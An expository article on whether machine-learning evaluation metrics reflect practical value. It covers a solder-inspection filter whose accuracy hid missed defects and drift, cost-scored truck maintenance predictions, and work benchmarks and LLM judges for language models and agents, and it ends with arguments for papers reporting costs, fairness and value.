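After machines solder small components onto a circuit board, a camera system measures the soldering spots. If a measurement falls outside the limits set by an engineer, an operator checks the board by hand. *Data of automated optical inspection of surface-mounted technology electronic production* (Pfab, Eichler and colleagues, 2024) describes 132 days of these checks on one line in Bavaria. The camera system rejected 440,274 soldering spots, but operators found real defects in only 4,622 of them, so about 99% of the rejections were false alarms.

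Pfab and Rothering propose putting a model between the camera system and the operator to clear the spots it classifies as false alarms. The factory cares about the slip rate $s$, which is the share of defects that the model clears by mistake, and the volume reduction $v$, which is the share of needless inspections that it saves. With defects as the positives, $s$ is one minus the sensitivity and $v$ is the specificity. Pfab and Rothering's targets are a slip rate of at most 1% and a volume reduction of at least 40%. The slip target is much stricter because clearing a defect makes things worse than they are today, whereas leaving a false alarm in the queue does not.

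They turned the targets into three metrics. V@S is the largest volume reduction the model could reach at any threshold that keeps slips within 1%. It uses the true labels of the test data to find that threshold, which nobody could do in production. Constrained volume reduction (cV) uses a threshold chosen beforehand:

$$cV=\begin{cases}v & \text{if } s<1\%\\ 1\%-s & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

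A negative cV therefore means that the model missed too many defects. The last metric, cAUC, uses a curve that plots the share of defects caught against the share of inspections saved at every threshold. It measures how much of the zone where both targets are met lies under the curve, and is negative if the curve never reaches that zone.

### The most accurate filter misses the target

Pfab and Rothering built their models from the first half of the recording, with a random fifth held back as a test set. They tried nearest neighbours, which compares each spot with similar past ones, two kinds of random forest, which combine many decision trees, and XGBoost, which builds trees one after another to correct earlier errors. They also tried a tool that selects models automatically. They first tuned the models for the area under the precision-recall curve (which they call AUC) and set thresholds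 with the Youden index, then repeated the process with cAUC and V@S instead. The table gives averages over ten runs.

| Filter | Accuracy | V@S | Defects slipped | Inspections saved | cV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "false alarm" | 99.2% | 0% | 100% | 100% | −0.99 |
| XGBoost, standard metrics | **99.3%** | **92.3%** | 7.8% | 99.3% | −0.07 |
| XGBoost, factory metrics | 59.9% | **92.3%** | 1.5% | 59.6% | 0.16 |
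| Random forest, factory metrics | 89.8% | 90.1% | 1.0% | 89.7% | **0.61** |
| Balanced forest, factory metrics | 79.9% | 79.6% | 0.8% | 79.7% | 0.42 |

In the first round, XGBoost ranked first on accuracy, F1, the precision-recall area and the Youden index, but it let through nearly eight times as many defects as the factory allows. Only the two forests from the second round met both targets on average, and both forests are less accurate than a dummy classifier that labels every alarm false.

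Whether the random forests are better than the first-round XGBoost model depends on how much harm a missed defect does compared with a needless inspection. The test set had about 44,000 spots, roughly 350 of them defective. XGBoost missed about 27 defects and raised some 300 false alarms for the operators to check. The random forest missed three or four and raised about 4,500. The forest is therefore better only if a missed defect does more harm than about 175 needless inspections. The Youden index, which at this prevalence weights a missed defect the same as about 124 false alarms, ranks XGBoost higher. Pfab and Rothering's targets favour the forest, which implies a higher weight, although setting the targets did not require specifying one.

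A hard limit can also produce unreasonable scores for filters close to it. A filter that saves 40% of inspections with a slip rate of 0.9% has a cV of 0.40, while one that saves 95% with a slip rate of 1.1% has a cV of −0.001. Pfab and Rothering object that F1 can reach 0.995 when a filter narrowly misses the targets. That filter would clear every false alarm and let through just 1% of the defects, which many factories would welcome.

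The factory's own metrics partly support the standard ones. V@S and cAUC, which don't depend on a threshold fixed beforehand, put XGBoost first, as the precision-recall area did, so the standard metric would have been enough to pick the best kind of model. V@S and the precision-recall area also both put the automatic tool second and a random forest third. The clearest disagreement was lower in the ranking. In the first round, nearest neighbours had a larger precision-recall area than the balanced forest (0.739 against 0.713), but within the 1% limit it could save no inspections, while the balanced forest could save 80%.

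### Choosing the threshold in advance

XGBoost lost its lead in the second round because of its thresholds. To choose a threshold without using the test set, Pfab and Rothering divided the training data into five parts. They trained on four, found the threshold with the best V@S on the fifth, repeated this for each part, and averaged the five thresholds. XGBoost saved 59.6% of inspections on average, with a standard deviation of 43 percentage points, so some runs must have cleared almost everything and others very little. Pfab and Rothering blame the averaging, because the five thresholds differed too much.

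The procedure also leaves no safety margin. Each part of the data contained about 280 defects, so the limit allowed two to be missed, and the threshold that saves the most inspections misses that many. On new data of the same kind, it would miss about 1% of defects and so break the limit about half the time. This fits the results, since the average cV suggests that the balanced forest stayed within the limit in about half of its ten runs and the random forest in about seven.

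A factory that wants to be 95% sure of missing no more than 1% of defects needs a stricter threshold that catches every defect in a sample of at least 299, because $0.99^{299}$ is about 0.05. With 350 defects to test on, the threshold would have to catch all of them. The stricter threshold gives up some of the savings. *Distribution-free false-alarm calibration and chance-corrected spatial evaluation for industrial anomaly detection* (2026) uses an old statistical bound of this type to limit false alarms.

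Other industrial studies found thresholds harder to get right than rankings. In *Anomaly detection for generic failure monitoring in robotic assembly, screwing and manipulation* (2025), F1 stayed low on a cabling task although AUC was above 0.98, because a good threshold was hard to find. *Evaluating Anomaly Detectors for Simulated Highly Imbalanced Industrial Classification Problems* (2026) found that, for most detectors, validation AUC predicted test AUC much more consistently than validation miss rate predicted test miss rate. This is a good reason to choose a model by AUC when defects are rare, but the factory's results will depend on the miss rate, which is less predictable.

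### Later boards

Pfab and Rothering then ran the two forests on the second half of the recording, in five consecutive slices of equal size.

| | Test set | Slice 1 | Slice 2 | Slice 3 | Slice 4 | Slice 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced forest: defects slipped | 0.8% | 7.3% | 5.3% | 8.6% | 9.4% | 9.3% |
| Balanced forest: inspections saved | 79.7% | 67.5% | 48.7% | 65.3% | 78.0% | 41.5% |
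| Random forest: defects slipped | 1.0% | 10.2% | 14.6% | 15.0% | 10.9% | 11.0% |
| Random forest: inspections saved | 89.7% | 66.7% | 52.4% | 65.4% | 76.0% | 39.7% |

Both filters failed at once, and none of the metrics had shown beforehand that they would. A badly placed threshold can't fully explain this, because moving a threshold trades slips against savings. One figure should have improved as the other got worse. Instead, both got worse in every slice, so the models separated defects from false alarms less well than before.

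The cause is drift, a change in the data over time. When Pfab and Rothering plotted the measurements, they found clusters of spots that appeared only during certain periods. Pfab and colleagues don't know what changed, but they suspect that somebody may have altered the camera system's program. They also note that soldering is sensitive to small outside influences.

The random test set hid the problem because its spots came from the same weeks as the training data, and sometimes probably from the same boards. If Pfab and Rothering had tested on the most recent spots, they would have seen the failure before choosing a filter. They recommend that researchers check their data for such patterns, or at least use the latest data as the test set. Since they publish later results only for the two forests, we can't tell whether XGBoost would have done better.

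Drift is especially hard to notice with this kind of filter because nobody checks whether the spots it clears are defective. Pfab and Rothering suggest rechecking a random sample. Suppose operators recheck one in twenty cleared spots in a slice like the test set, which covers about two weeks. If the filter saves 90% of inspections, that is about 2,000 extra checks. Even if the filter misses 10% of defects, the sample will contain only one or two of the missed defects on average. The factory would probably need several such periods to be sure something was wrong, unless it checked the most doubtful spots first.

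### Trucks scored by cost

A contest at a 2024 data analysis conference priced errors instead of setting targets. Contestants used sensor data to predict how close an unnamed engine component in Scania trucks was to failing, on a scale from 0 (healthy) to 4 (about to fail). According to *SCANIA Component X Dataset* (2024), an unnecessary workshop check costs 7 to 10 units, and missing a failing truck or warning too late costs 200 to 500, with the highest price for an unexpected breakdown on the road. *An Empirical Study on Predictive Maintenance for Component X* (Dimidov, Jafarnejad and Frank, 2026) compares its result with three earlier ones on 5,045 test trucks. The first two rows of this table are calculated from the price list without a model.

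| Approach | Total cost |
|---|---|
| Warn about no truck | 56,100 |
| Warn that every truck is about to fail | 49,671 |
| Earlier XGBoost model | 49,671 |
| Earlier graph neural network | 47,612 |
| Earlier recurrent neural network | 39,123 |
| XGBoost model of Dimidov and colleagues | **37,733** |

One published model cost exactly as much as sending every truck to the workshop, probably because it flagged every truck. The best result is 24% cheaper than that policy, although the model classifies only 36% of the trucks correctly, compared with 97% if it never issued a warning.

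The lowest-cost model gives some warning for 128 of the 142 failing trucks, but also for 64% of the healthy ones, and needless checks make up 82% of its cost. Dimidov and colleagues acknowledge that this is close to ordinary preventive maintenance, and that the contest never specified the cost at which a fleet manager would prefer predictions to a fixed schedule. The score can therefore rank the models, but it can't show whether any of them beats what fleets do now.

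Balanced accuracy, the average share of correct predictions across the five classes, would have been an unreliable substitute for cost. Dimidov and colleagues trained ten versions each of three tree-based models. Average balanced accuracy ranked the three models in the same order as average cost on the test trucks, but in the reverse order on the validation trucks. The differences in balanced accuracy were about 0.01, no larger than those between versions of the same model. Dimidov and colleagues chose their final model by its cost on the validation trucks. Another of their models had a lower cost on the test trucks (36,724), but they had no legitimate way of knowing that beforehand.

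### What operators do with the output

A factory can also save work without changing the model. In *Region-Aware Multi-View Inspection Using Deep Learning and Domain-Informed Decision Fusion* (2026), a detector looked for defects in images of manufactured components. The researchers then wrote rules, based on the factory's acceptance criteria, for deciding which detections justify rejecting a component. The rules reduced false rejects from 576 to 109 per 1,000 good components. The detector's output did not change, so no metric computed on its individual detections would have improved. The rules still rejected all 104 defective components, but a sample of that size is compatible with a long-run miss rate of up to about 2.8%, which is too high for the circuit board factory.

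*AI-Driven Collaborative Assembly Line Inspection* (Ünal, Okasha and colleagues, 2026) measured inspection time and staffing at Silverline, a Turkish maker of kitchen appliances. A robot arm moves a camera over each cooker hood, and a model marks possible defects for an operator to verify. The model is only about 85% accurate, mainly because it marks the lit button icons on white hoods as defects. Even so, the time to check a hood fell from 82 to 61 seconds, and the station needed one operator instead of three.

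Ünal and colleagues built the system themselves and compared the station before and after installing it, without a control group. A second robot also took over some functional tests, so the defect detector may account for only part of the gain. The team considered 85% acceptable for the pilot because the operator checks every mark, so a false alarm does little harm. But checking the marks does not catch defects that the model fails to mark. Operators looked at the hoods 82% less often than before, so they had fewer chances to notice such defects themselves, and Ünal and colleagues do not report how many the model missed.

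## Do benchmark scores for language models and agents track value at work?

The circuit board factory could write down targets for its filter because the filter had one job. A language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to produce text, has many. One customer uses it to draft contracts and another to repair software. An agent is a language model that can also open files, run programs and carry out tasks in many steps. Nobody can put a general price on the mistakes these systems make, because a wrong date costs little in a newsletter and a lot in a contract.

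Developers therefore compare these models on benchmarks, usually by pass rate, the share of tasks that a model completes correctly. This is accuracy measured over tasks instead of payments. Every task counts the same, so the mix of tasks determines how much each kind of work counts, as prices did for the payment company. Suppose agent M completes 90% of programming tasks but only 20% of spreadsheet tasks, while agent N completes 60% of both. On a benchmark with four programming tasks for every spreadsheet task, M passes 76% and N passes 60%. In an office with four spreadsheet tasks for every programming task, M would pass 34% and N would still pass 60%.

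### Experts compare finished work

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers 44 occupations in the nine largest sectors of the US economy, chosen for having the highest total wages among those done mostly on a computer. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience turned their own past work into 1,320 tasks, with the files a colleague would need. For 220 of these, other professionals in the same occupation compared a model's work with an expert's, without being told which was which. In October 2025 the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, did at least as well as the expert on 47.6% of them. Much stronger models have appeared since, so this figure is out of date.

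The graders agreed with each other only 71% of the time, so a gap of a few points between two models is hard to interpret. The tasks also came with complete instructions, which few managers write. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the instructions to 42% of their length, OpenAI's GPT-5 did worse because it struggled to work out the context.

Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026), in *GDPx*, call choosing tasks by their share of the economy a mistake, because they expect the first trillion dollars of AI revenue to come from a few sectors. Their benchmark covers eleven fields, including chip design, finance and law, and leaves out government and real estate. That seems reasonable for an investor. A company that manages apartment buildings would learn more from GDPval, though neither benchmark matches its own mix of work.

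### The cost of a finished task

A bad draft costs more than a missing one, since somebody has to read it before finding out that it is bad. Patwardhan and colleagues put this into a formula. An expert asks the model, checks the result, and does the task alone if the result isn't good enough:

$$\text{Expected time}=M+R+(1-w)\,H$$

$M$ is the time the model takes, $R$ the time to check its work, $H$ the time the expert needs without help, and $w$ the model's win rate. On average, $H$ was 404 minutes and $R$ was 109. GPT-5 took under five minutes and had a win rate of 39%, so the expected time, $M + R + (1-w)H$, is about 360 minutes. The model was 90 times as fast as the expert, but using it would save only 11% of the expert's time.

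Under the formula, a model that takes five minutes saves time only if its win rate is above about 28%. GPT-4o, an older model with a win rate of 12.5%, would have made the experts slower. Checking time matters as much as the win rate. Halving checking time would have saved 54 minutes with GPT-5, the same as raising the win rate by 13 points. A developer could reduce checking time by making the model show its sources or mark doubtful figures, without changing its benchmark score.

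The formula assumes that the expert recognises every bad result. Experts rated about 3% of GPT-5's losing entries, or a little under 2% of all tasks, as catastrophic, for instance because they gave a wrong diagnosis or recommended fraud. GPT-5 saved about 55 dollars per task at US median wages. If the expert overlooked every catastrophe, the saving would disappear once the average catastrophe cost more than about 3,000 dollars. If the expert caught nine in ten, that threshold would rise to about 30,000 dollars. Patwardhan and colleagues say their figures leave this cost out. A pass rate also leaves it out, since a wrong diagnosis and a badly formatted slide each count as one failure. The fraud counts had the same weakness when thieves stole very different amounts.

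Companies also have to pay for the model, and its list price is a poor guide to what a task will cost. Developers charge by the token, a fragment of a word, and models use different numbers of tokens for the same task. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that OpenAI priced GPT-6 Astra at 2.5 times its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. On programming tasks, the new model used a third as many tokens, so each task cost about the same, and it scored two points higher. It also matched Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at less than half the cost per task. On a broader set of tests, it scored the same as its predecessor, and the token savings did not offset the higher price. The new model is therefore better value for programming, but a company that buys it for general work may pay more for the same result.

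Models with similar pass rates can differ widely in running time. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* tests agents on 122 professional tasks. Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 56 tasks passed (45.9%), and Kimi 3.1 Pro passed 53 (43.4%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. The listed running times are 157 hours for Gemini and 61 for Kimi. The leaderboard also gives Gemini a "score" of 77.4%, apparently because it includes credit for partly finished work. The pass rate is more relevant to a buyer who wants finished work.

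### Paid projects

Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, tested agents on 240 projects that mostly came from freelancers' paid work, so they did not have to guess what a task is worth. The projects include product design, architecture, video and data analysis. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost 200 dollars. Evaluators compare an agent's work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

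In October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5% on the freelance projects, and the best model scored close to 50% on GDPval. Both tests are meant to measure economically valuable work, but GDPval's tasks are shorter and more like office paperwork, while many of the freelance projects need design software and visual judgment. Either figure alone would have been a very misleading guide to how much work AI could take over.

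The automation rate then rose quickly. In the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, published less than a year after the benchmark's release, Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8%, Claude Opus 4.8 reached 8.3% and GPT-5.5 reached 6.3%. These agents also had a better setup than earlier ones, each with up to 24 hours per project, a desktop with more than 30 professional programs, and a second agent to criticise its work. Anthropic and OpenAI have both released newer models since.

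Mazeika and colleagues also propose a monetary measure called autoflation, the percentage by which the total cost of the projects would fall if each went to the cheapest worker, human or AI, who could complete it. The measure is close to what a client wants, but it assumes the client knows in advance which projects the agent will complete, and it leaves out the cost of failed attempts and checking.

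Those costs can be large. The Center for AI Safety capped spending by Fable 5 at 150 dollars per project. If Fable 5 spent the full amount on every project and succeeded on 15.8%, each accepted project would cost about 950 dollars, compared with the 633 dollars that professionals charged on average. The true figure is lower because most projects did not reach the cap. A client could also avoid many failures by giving the agent only the kinds of project it is good at. Project length doesn't help identify them, since the agents' success rates did not fall on projects that take people longer.

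### Code that passes and code that people accept

Programming benchmarks can check an answer by running it. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 real bug fixes from twelve popular Python projects, and a model passes if its proposed code change makes the project's tests succeed. The research group Epoch AI notes that the benchmark mainly tests simple repairs in well-known projects.

METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, asked how many of the passing patches a project would want. It recruited four maintainers, the people who decide which changes go into a project, from three of the twelve projects. Without knowing who had written each patch, they reviewed 296 by five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025, mixed with 47 by people that the projects had accepted years before. The maintainers would have merged only 68% of the human patches, which shows how much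 such decisions vary. METR therefore divided the models' merge rates by 68%.

Even after that correction, the merge rate was 24 points below the pass rate, and maintainers would have turned down roughly half of the patches that passed. Some patches did not fix the bug or broke something else. Others worked but were wordy or ignored the project's style. A team comparing GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 by pass rate would have seen almost no difference, since they passed the tests on 61 and 60 of the 95 tasks, but METR found GPT-5 substantially weaker than Anthropic's models on code quality.

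Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI points out that programmers write tests to check one particular change, so the tests may reject other good solutions. METR had its maintainers review some failed patches, and they found a wrongly rejected patch for only 1 of 27 bugs, so the errors on this benchmark mostly inflate the models' scores.

METR does not conclude that agents cannot write acceptable code, because each model had one attempt and no feedback, while a human programmer would revise the patch after the maintainer's comments. Better instructions might also fix many of the style problems. METR found weak signs that the merge rate was rising more slowly than the pass rate, but these mostly disappeared when it excluded GPT-5 and kept only models that were state of the art when released.

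### Are programmers faster?

METR also ran the nearest thing to a live test. Experienced programmers listed tasks they planned to do on their own open-source projects, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. Programmers took 19% longer when AI was allowed, though most people had expected it to speed up the work because early-2025 models could solve 40% to 52% of SWE-bench Verified problems without help.

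METR (2026) started a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 programmers, ten of them from the first trial.

| Trial | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Late 2025, programmers from the first trial | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Late 2025, new programmers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

The second trial points to a gain, although both intervals include zero. METR no longer trusts the method, because programmers were avoiding work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of them said they had held back some tasks that they did not want to do without it. Others refused to take part, and a cut in pay from 150 to 50 dollars an hour probably contributed. One participant finished none of the tasks in which AI was forbidden. Some also ran several agents at once and could not say how long any one task had taken.

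The missing tasks are probably those on which AI helps most, so METR thinks the true gain is larger than the trial found. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), a blogger's reanalysis, supports this. The speedup was 6% across all tasks, but 12% on tasks that programmers had expected AI to shorten substantially. Their expectations were therefore somewhat informative, although METR found in its first trial that programmers' estimates of their speedup can be quite unreliable.

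The trial measured time, which is only a proxy for value. Some programmers said that they chose different tasks when they used AI, or that the code quality and the amount of testing and documentation differed for the same task. If AI leads a programmer to spend an hour on something useful that they would otherwise never have done, the trial can't record it as a gain.

### Language models as judges

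Expert graders are slow and expensive, and each GDPval comparison took over an hour. Companies therefore increasingly use a language model as the judge, which gives them a new kind of offline metric.

LinkedIn does this for its search engine. *SAGE* (Le, Lu et al., 2026) explains that the product team first writes a policy on what counts as a good match, including whether a search for entry-level jobs should return a job where experience is preferred but beginners are welcome. Experts then grade a few hundred results from 0 to 4, and a language model grades the same results using the policy. Where the grades differ, the team looks for the cause, such as a vague policy or a line the expert missed in a long job advertisement. The team corrects the mistake and tries again.

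LinkedIn measures agreement with a weighted kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. In searches for people, the judge's agreement with the experts rose from 0.67 to 0.77, compared with 0.83 between experts. LinkedIn then trained a much smaller model to imitate the judge at about a ninetieth of the cost. The smaller model agrees with the experts slightly less (0.73) but can grade tens of millions of results a day.

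LinkedIn can try out a new model on past searches without waiting for clicks, because a judge can grade results that no user has seen. This cut the time to choose models for a live test from two weeks to three days.

The judge also measures whether a result fits what the member asked for, which clicks don't. During a fault in the live system, the share of poor matches among the top ten results rose by 40% in a week. LinkedIn's closest engagement metric, the number of jobs members dismissed for each one they applied to, barely changed. Le and colleagues conclude that the engagement metric missed the damage. They are probably right, since the ratio stays the same when dismissals and applications fall in the same proportion. But it would also stay the same if members didn't mind the poor matches, and the judge's ratings can't show whether they did.

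LinkedIn next trained a small model on the judge's grades and used it to filter job alerts. In two successive live tests, poor matches fell by 29% and 51%. That is weak evidence, because the same judge graded the training data and the test results. LinkedIn's daily users also rose by 0.12% and 0.13%, which is better evidence because the judge had no part in measuring it. These results don't show whether more members found jobs.

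A judge that works well on today's models may fail on better ones. The Center for AI Safety built a judge for the Remote Labor Index, adjusted it until it matched the human evaluators on four earlier models, and then tried it on two newer ones.

| Agent | Projects accepted by people | Projects accepted by the AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| Four earlier models combined | 3.3% | About 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
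| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

For one project, the client wanted a 3D model of a bathroom and realistic pictures of it. GPT-5.5 made an attractive picture with an image generator, but its 3D model was crude and misshapen. To notice this, a judge has to open the file in design software and look around, which is the kind of work that agents were still bad at. The judge did rank the models in nearly the right order, so it can help to choose between agents. But a client who used it to decide whether to replace a freelancer would expect two to three times as many acceptable projects as they would get.

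### Benchmarks that fill up

A benchmark stops being useful for comparing models when they get nearly everything right. OpenAI's September 2026 announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists scores of 98% on the hardest tier of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath and 100% on the security benchmark ExploitBench, so no later model can do noticeably better on either.

Astra also scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of abstract puzzles. The news site EconoTimes (2026) reports that the same model scored 62.7% when the benchmark's organisers used their standard software to connect it to the puzzles. A company that builds its own software around a model could see an equally large difference, in either direction.

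When models approach the maximum score on a benchmark, researchers replace it with a harder one. The best model scored just 12% on GDPx when the benchmark launched in November 2026. Its makers present this as a strength, and the difficulty does help to tell the best models apart. But the score doesn't mean that AI can do 12% of the work in finance or law, because a test that has to stay difficult will leave out much of the routine work that fills most people's days. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) add in *We tried to automate Epoch* that benchmark designers favour tasks that are easy to grade, and that developers sometimes train their models for the test. Both practices make a high score less informative about ordinary jobs.

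### Does use grow where scores grow?

If benchmark gains matter to companies, their staff should use the models more where scores improve most. OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* (2026) looks for this pattern among its business customers. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Says Business Requests to Frontier Reasoning Models Tripled in Seven Months* (2026), weekly requests to OpenAI's most capable models rose 3.5-fold per active user between April and November 2026, while all requests rose 1.4-fold. Departments where GPT-5.6 had gained more on GDPval tended to shift more of their requests to these models, with a correlation of 0.34 across 19 departments.

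That correlation is higher than the −0.1 that Booking.com found between offline scores and business results, but it accounts for only about 12% of the variation between departments. With 19 departments, the usual approximation gives a 95% interval for the correlation from about −0.14 to 0.69. OpenAI itself says that benchmarks leave out much of what drives use.

People are giving AI more work. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, found that active users of Codex, OpenAI's agent for programming and other work, increased more than fivefold in the first half of 2026. The share of individual users who gave it at least one task that would take an experienced person over eight hours grew nearly tenfold. So many people probably would not hand over longer and longer tasks if the results were useless, so this growth is indirect evidence of value, and it came as benchmark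 scores were also rising. Johnston and colleagues also report that the median employee in a legal role at OpenAI generated 13 times as many tokens in June 2026 as in the previous November. That figure is much less informative, because tokens measure the computing used rather than the work done. GPT-6 Astra, for example, needed a third as many tokens as its predecessor for the same programming tasks.

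An employer can't tell from any of this how much a model will help in a particular job. Epoch AI tested that on its own work by giving six models 11 realistic tasks, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Hong and colleagues graded the results by the standards they apply to staff, and the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, earned 65% of the marks on average. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) then tested their successors and four other models. The successors top Epoch's index of benchmark results, but none of the six models met the standard for an employee.

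Eleven tasks from one research group are a small sample, and another employer might have lower standards. The work a model saves also depends on what it gets wrong, so a score of 65% doesn't mean that it saves 65% of the work. If an article falls short only because it lacks a chart that anyone can add in ten minutes, the model has saved most of a day. If a number somewhere in the text is wrong, an editor may have to check every number to find it.

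## Should published research report more than error metrics?

Epoch AI could judge models by its own standards because it had its own work to test them on. Researchers who publish a new method usually don't know who will use it or for what. They test it on stored data, report error metrics and leave readers to work out how useful it would be to them. Critics in the field want journals and conferences to ask for more than error metrics.

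### What papers report

Flores and colleagues used a language model to survey which metrics papers use. Among 2024 papers with binary classifiers, 55.8% used accuracy at ICML, a general machine learning conference, and 61.3% did at FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability. Even at CHIL, a health conference where most papers used AUC, 33.6% used accuracy. Fewer than 15% of papers used the Brier score.

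The researchers checked only a handful of these results by hand, but found the counts for accuracy and AUC reliable. The Brier figure is less reliable because their instructions left that score off the list of metric names the model could put in its summary. The instructions also didn't ask about speed, fairness or staff time, so the survey can't show how many papers covered them.

In *The Technological Emergence of AutoML*, Scriven, Kedziora and colleagues (2022) looked for measures other than error in 169 papers, published over ten years, that applied AutoML to practical problems in medicine, transport and other industries. AutoML is software that chooses and tunes models automatically. Only 22 papers (13%) reported computing time, and 23 (13.6%) used a criterion other than error and computing time, such as expected financial benefit. The most common reasons for using AutoML were that it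 saves effort and makes up for a lack of expertise, yet only two papers recorded the hours people spent.

Hutchinson, Rostamzadeh and colleagues read 200 papers on computer vision and language, from leading conferences between 2017 and 2021, for *Evaluation Gaps in Machine Learning Practice* (2022). None of the papers analysed fairness, few broke results down by subgroup, and most gave a single figure without error bars.

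In *Machine Learning that Matters*, Wagstaff (2012) reviewed the papers from ICML 2011 and found that only one of the 148 with experiments interpreted its results in terms of the field the data came from.

### What practitioners measure

Shankar, Garcia and colleagues (2022), in *Operationalizing Machine Learning*, interviewed 18 engineers who keep models running at companies, in fields from advertising to self-driving cars. Eight stressed that a model's evaluation should include the figures the product team cares about, such as the share of visitors who subscribe. One starts every project by finding out which metric the customers care about. Another thinks many projects fail because nobody measures anything that brings the organisation value.

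The researchers found these engineers through their own contacts and through online groups for people who run models in production. The sample probably leans towards teams that take evaluation seriously, so it can't show how common the practice is.

The engineers didn't want everyone to invent their own measures, though. Seven recalled bugs caused by colleagues having different ideas of what a model had to pass. At a retail company, every engineer on one model had their own slightly modified copy of the main evaluation code, until the company set out to standardise it. A manager in advertising said that when a lot of revenue depends on a model, nobody can launch it on a "subjective opinion" that it is better.

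### The broader criteria, and whose interests they serve

The table lists the criteria that come up most often besides error. The last column shows who in a company tends to want each one, according to Scriven and colleagues.

| Criterion | What one could measure | Who tends to care |
|---|---|---|
| Running cost | Money spent on computing per 1,000 predictions | Managers |
| Speed | Time a user waits for an answer | Staff who deploy the model |
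| Interpretability | Whether a person can find out why the model gave an answer | Analysts, auditors |
| Robustness | Extra errors on data unlike the training data | Staff who deploy the model |
| Fairness | Difference in error rates between groups of people | Risk and governance staff |
| Upkeep | Hours of repair and retraining per month | Staff who deploy the model |
| Human workload | Hours people spend building the model or checking its output | Managers, data scientists |

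Judging models by more than error metrics can reverse their ranking. One engineer interviewed worked at a large cloud computing company that uses a model to allocate resources among customers. Early in the Covid pandemic, the company used fixed rules to reserve resources for hospitals. A change that raised the overall metric could therefore fail to reach production if it hurt critical customers.

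Suppose the current system serves 9,600 of 10,000 requests, including 198 of the 200 from hospitals, and a new one serves 9,700 but only 180 from hospitals. The new system has a higher success rate because it serves 118 more requests from ordinary customers, but it serves 18 fewer from hospitals. The old system is better if turning away a hospital does at least as much harm as turning away seven other customers. The company evidently thought it did, but the ordinary customers who lost out may have disagreed.

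Conflicts like this also arise inside a company. Scriven and colleagues write that the staff who deploy a model usually take its accuracy for granted and have no interest in explanations, while auditors want explanations above all. People who agree on a criterion may still disagree about which model meets it. A finance engineer in the interviews preferred decision trees to neural networks because trees are easier to maintain. An engineer at a self-driving car company wanted to use neural networks more for the same reason, since one large model can replace a chain of small ones that break each other.

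De Unánue and Sobrino argue that an organisation's stakeholders should choose the objectives, and that data scientists should show them the consequences of each option. This makes it clear that data scientists should not decide, but less clear which stakeholders should. When a prosecutor's office ranks its cases, the prosecutors, the victims and the accused all have a stake, but only the prosecutors are likely to take part in the decision.

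In some public policy projects, making a model fairer barely reduced its accuracy, so the conflict between fairness and accuracy is sometimes smaller than people expect. But some definitions of fairness contradict each other mathematically, so somebody has to choose between them. Researchers who publish a model can't make that choice, but they can report results separately for each group so that the people who decide can see who would lose.

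### The case for asking more of papers

Wagstaff's main argument is that the same percentage means different things in different fields. An accuracy of 80% might be enough for classifying irises, but someone about to eat a wild mushroom might want 99% or more. She concludes that scores from different fields only seem comparable because they have the same range. Averaging a method's accuracy over a dozen data sets makes this problem worse.

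She proposes measuring money saved, lives saved or hours of work avoided wherever possible. At the least, a paper should explain how its gain in accuracy would affect the field the data came from. She also suggests that journals print short comments by experts from that field who were not involved in the research. Her example of good practice is a study of babies who run short of oxygen during birth. The researchers worked with doctors and reported that they could detect half of the cases early enough to intervene, with a false positive rate of 7.5%. A hospital can use those figures, although a clinical trial still has to show whether babies benefit.

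Wagstaff thinks papers seldom get that far because reviewers reward new algorithms and theory and don't ask about use. *Fostering the Ecosystem of AI for Social Impact* (2025) makes much the same complaint thirteen years later. It asks machine learning conferences to accept papers that study whether better prediction led to better outcomes for a partner organisation, even if the method is not new.

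Casati, Noël and Yang (2021), in *On the Value of ML Models*, show that a paper can take value into account without knowing anyone's prices. They consider models that may decline to answer, as when a chatbot passes a question to a human. Their measure is

$$\text{Value per case}=\frac{\text{right answers}-\omega\times\text{wrong answers}}{\text{all cases}}$$

where $\omega$ is the loss from a wrong answer divided by the gain from a right one, both compared with passing the case on. A model should answer only when the probability that it is right exceeds $\omega/(1+\omega)$.

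Suppose two calibrated models each answer 1,000 questions. Model J gets 900 right and gives every answer 90% confidence. Model K gets only 850 right, but it separates the easy questions from the hard ones. It gives 700 answers 99% confidence and gets 693 of them right, and it gives the other 300 about 52% confidence and gets 157 right.

| Loss from a wrong answer, relative to the gain from a right one | Value of J | Value of K |
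|---|---|---|
| 0 | **0.90** | 0.85 |
| 1 | **0.80** | 0.70 |
| 3 | 0.60 | **0.67** |
| 10 | 0 | **0.62** |

Model K is worth more than model J once the penalty for a wrong answer is about 2.2 times the gain from a right one. At a penalty of 10 times the gain, J should pass every question to a human, because its 90% confidence is just below the 91% threshold. Accuracy ranks J first at every penalty. Casati and colleagues conclude that learning when to trust an answer is valuable in itself, and that researchers get no credit for it on a benchmark based on accuracy.

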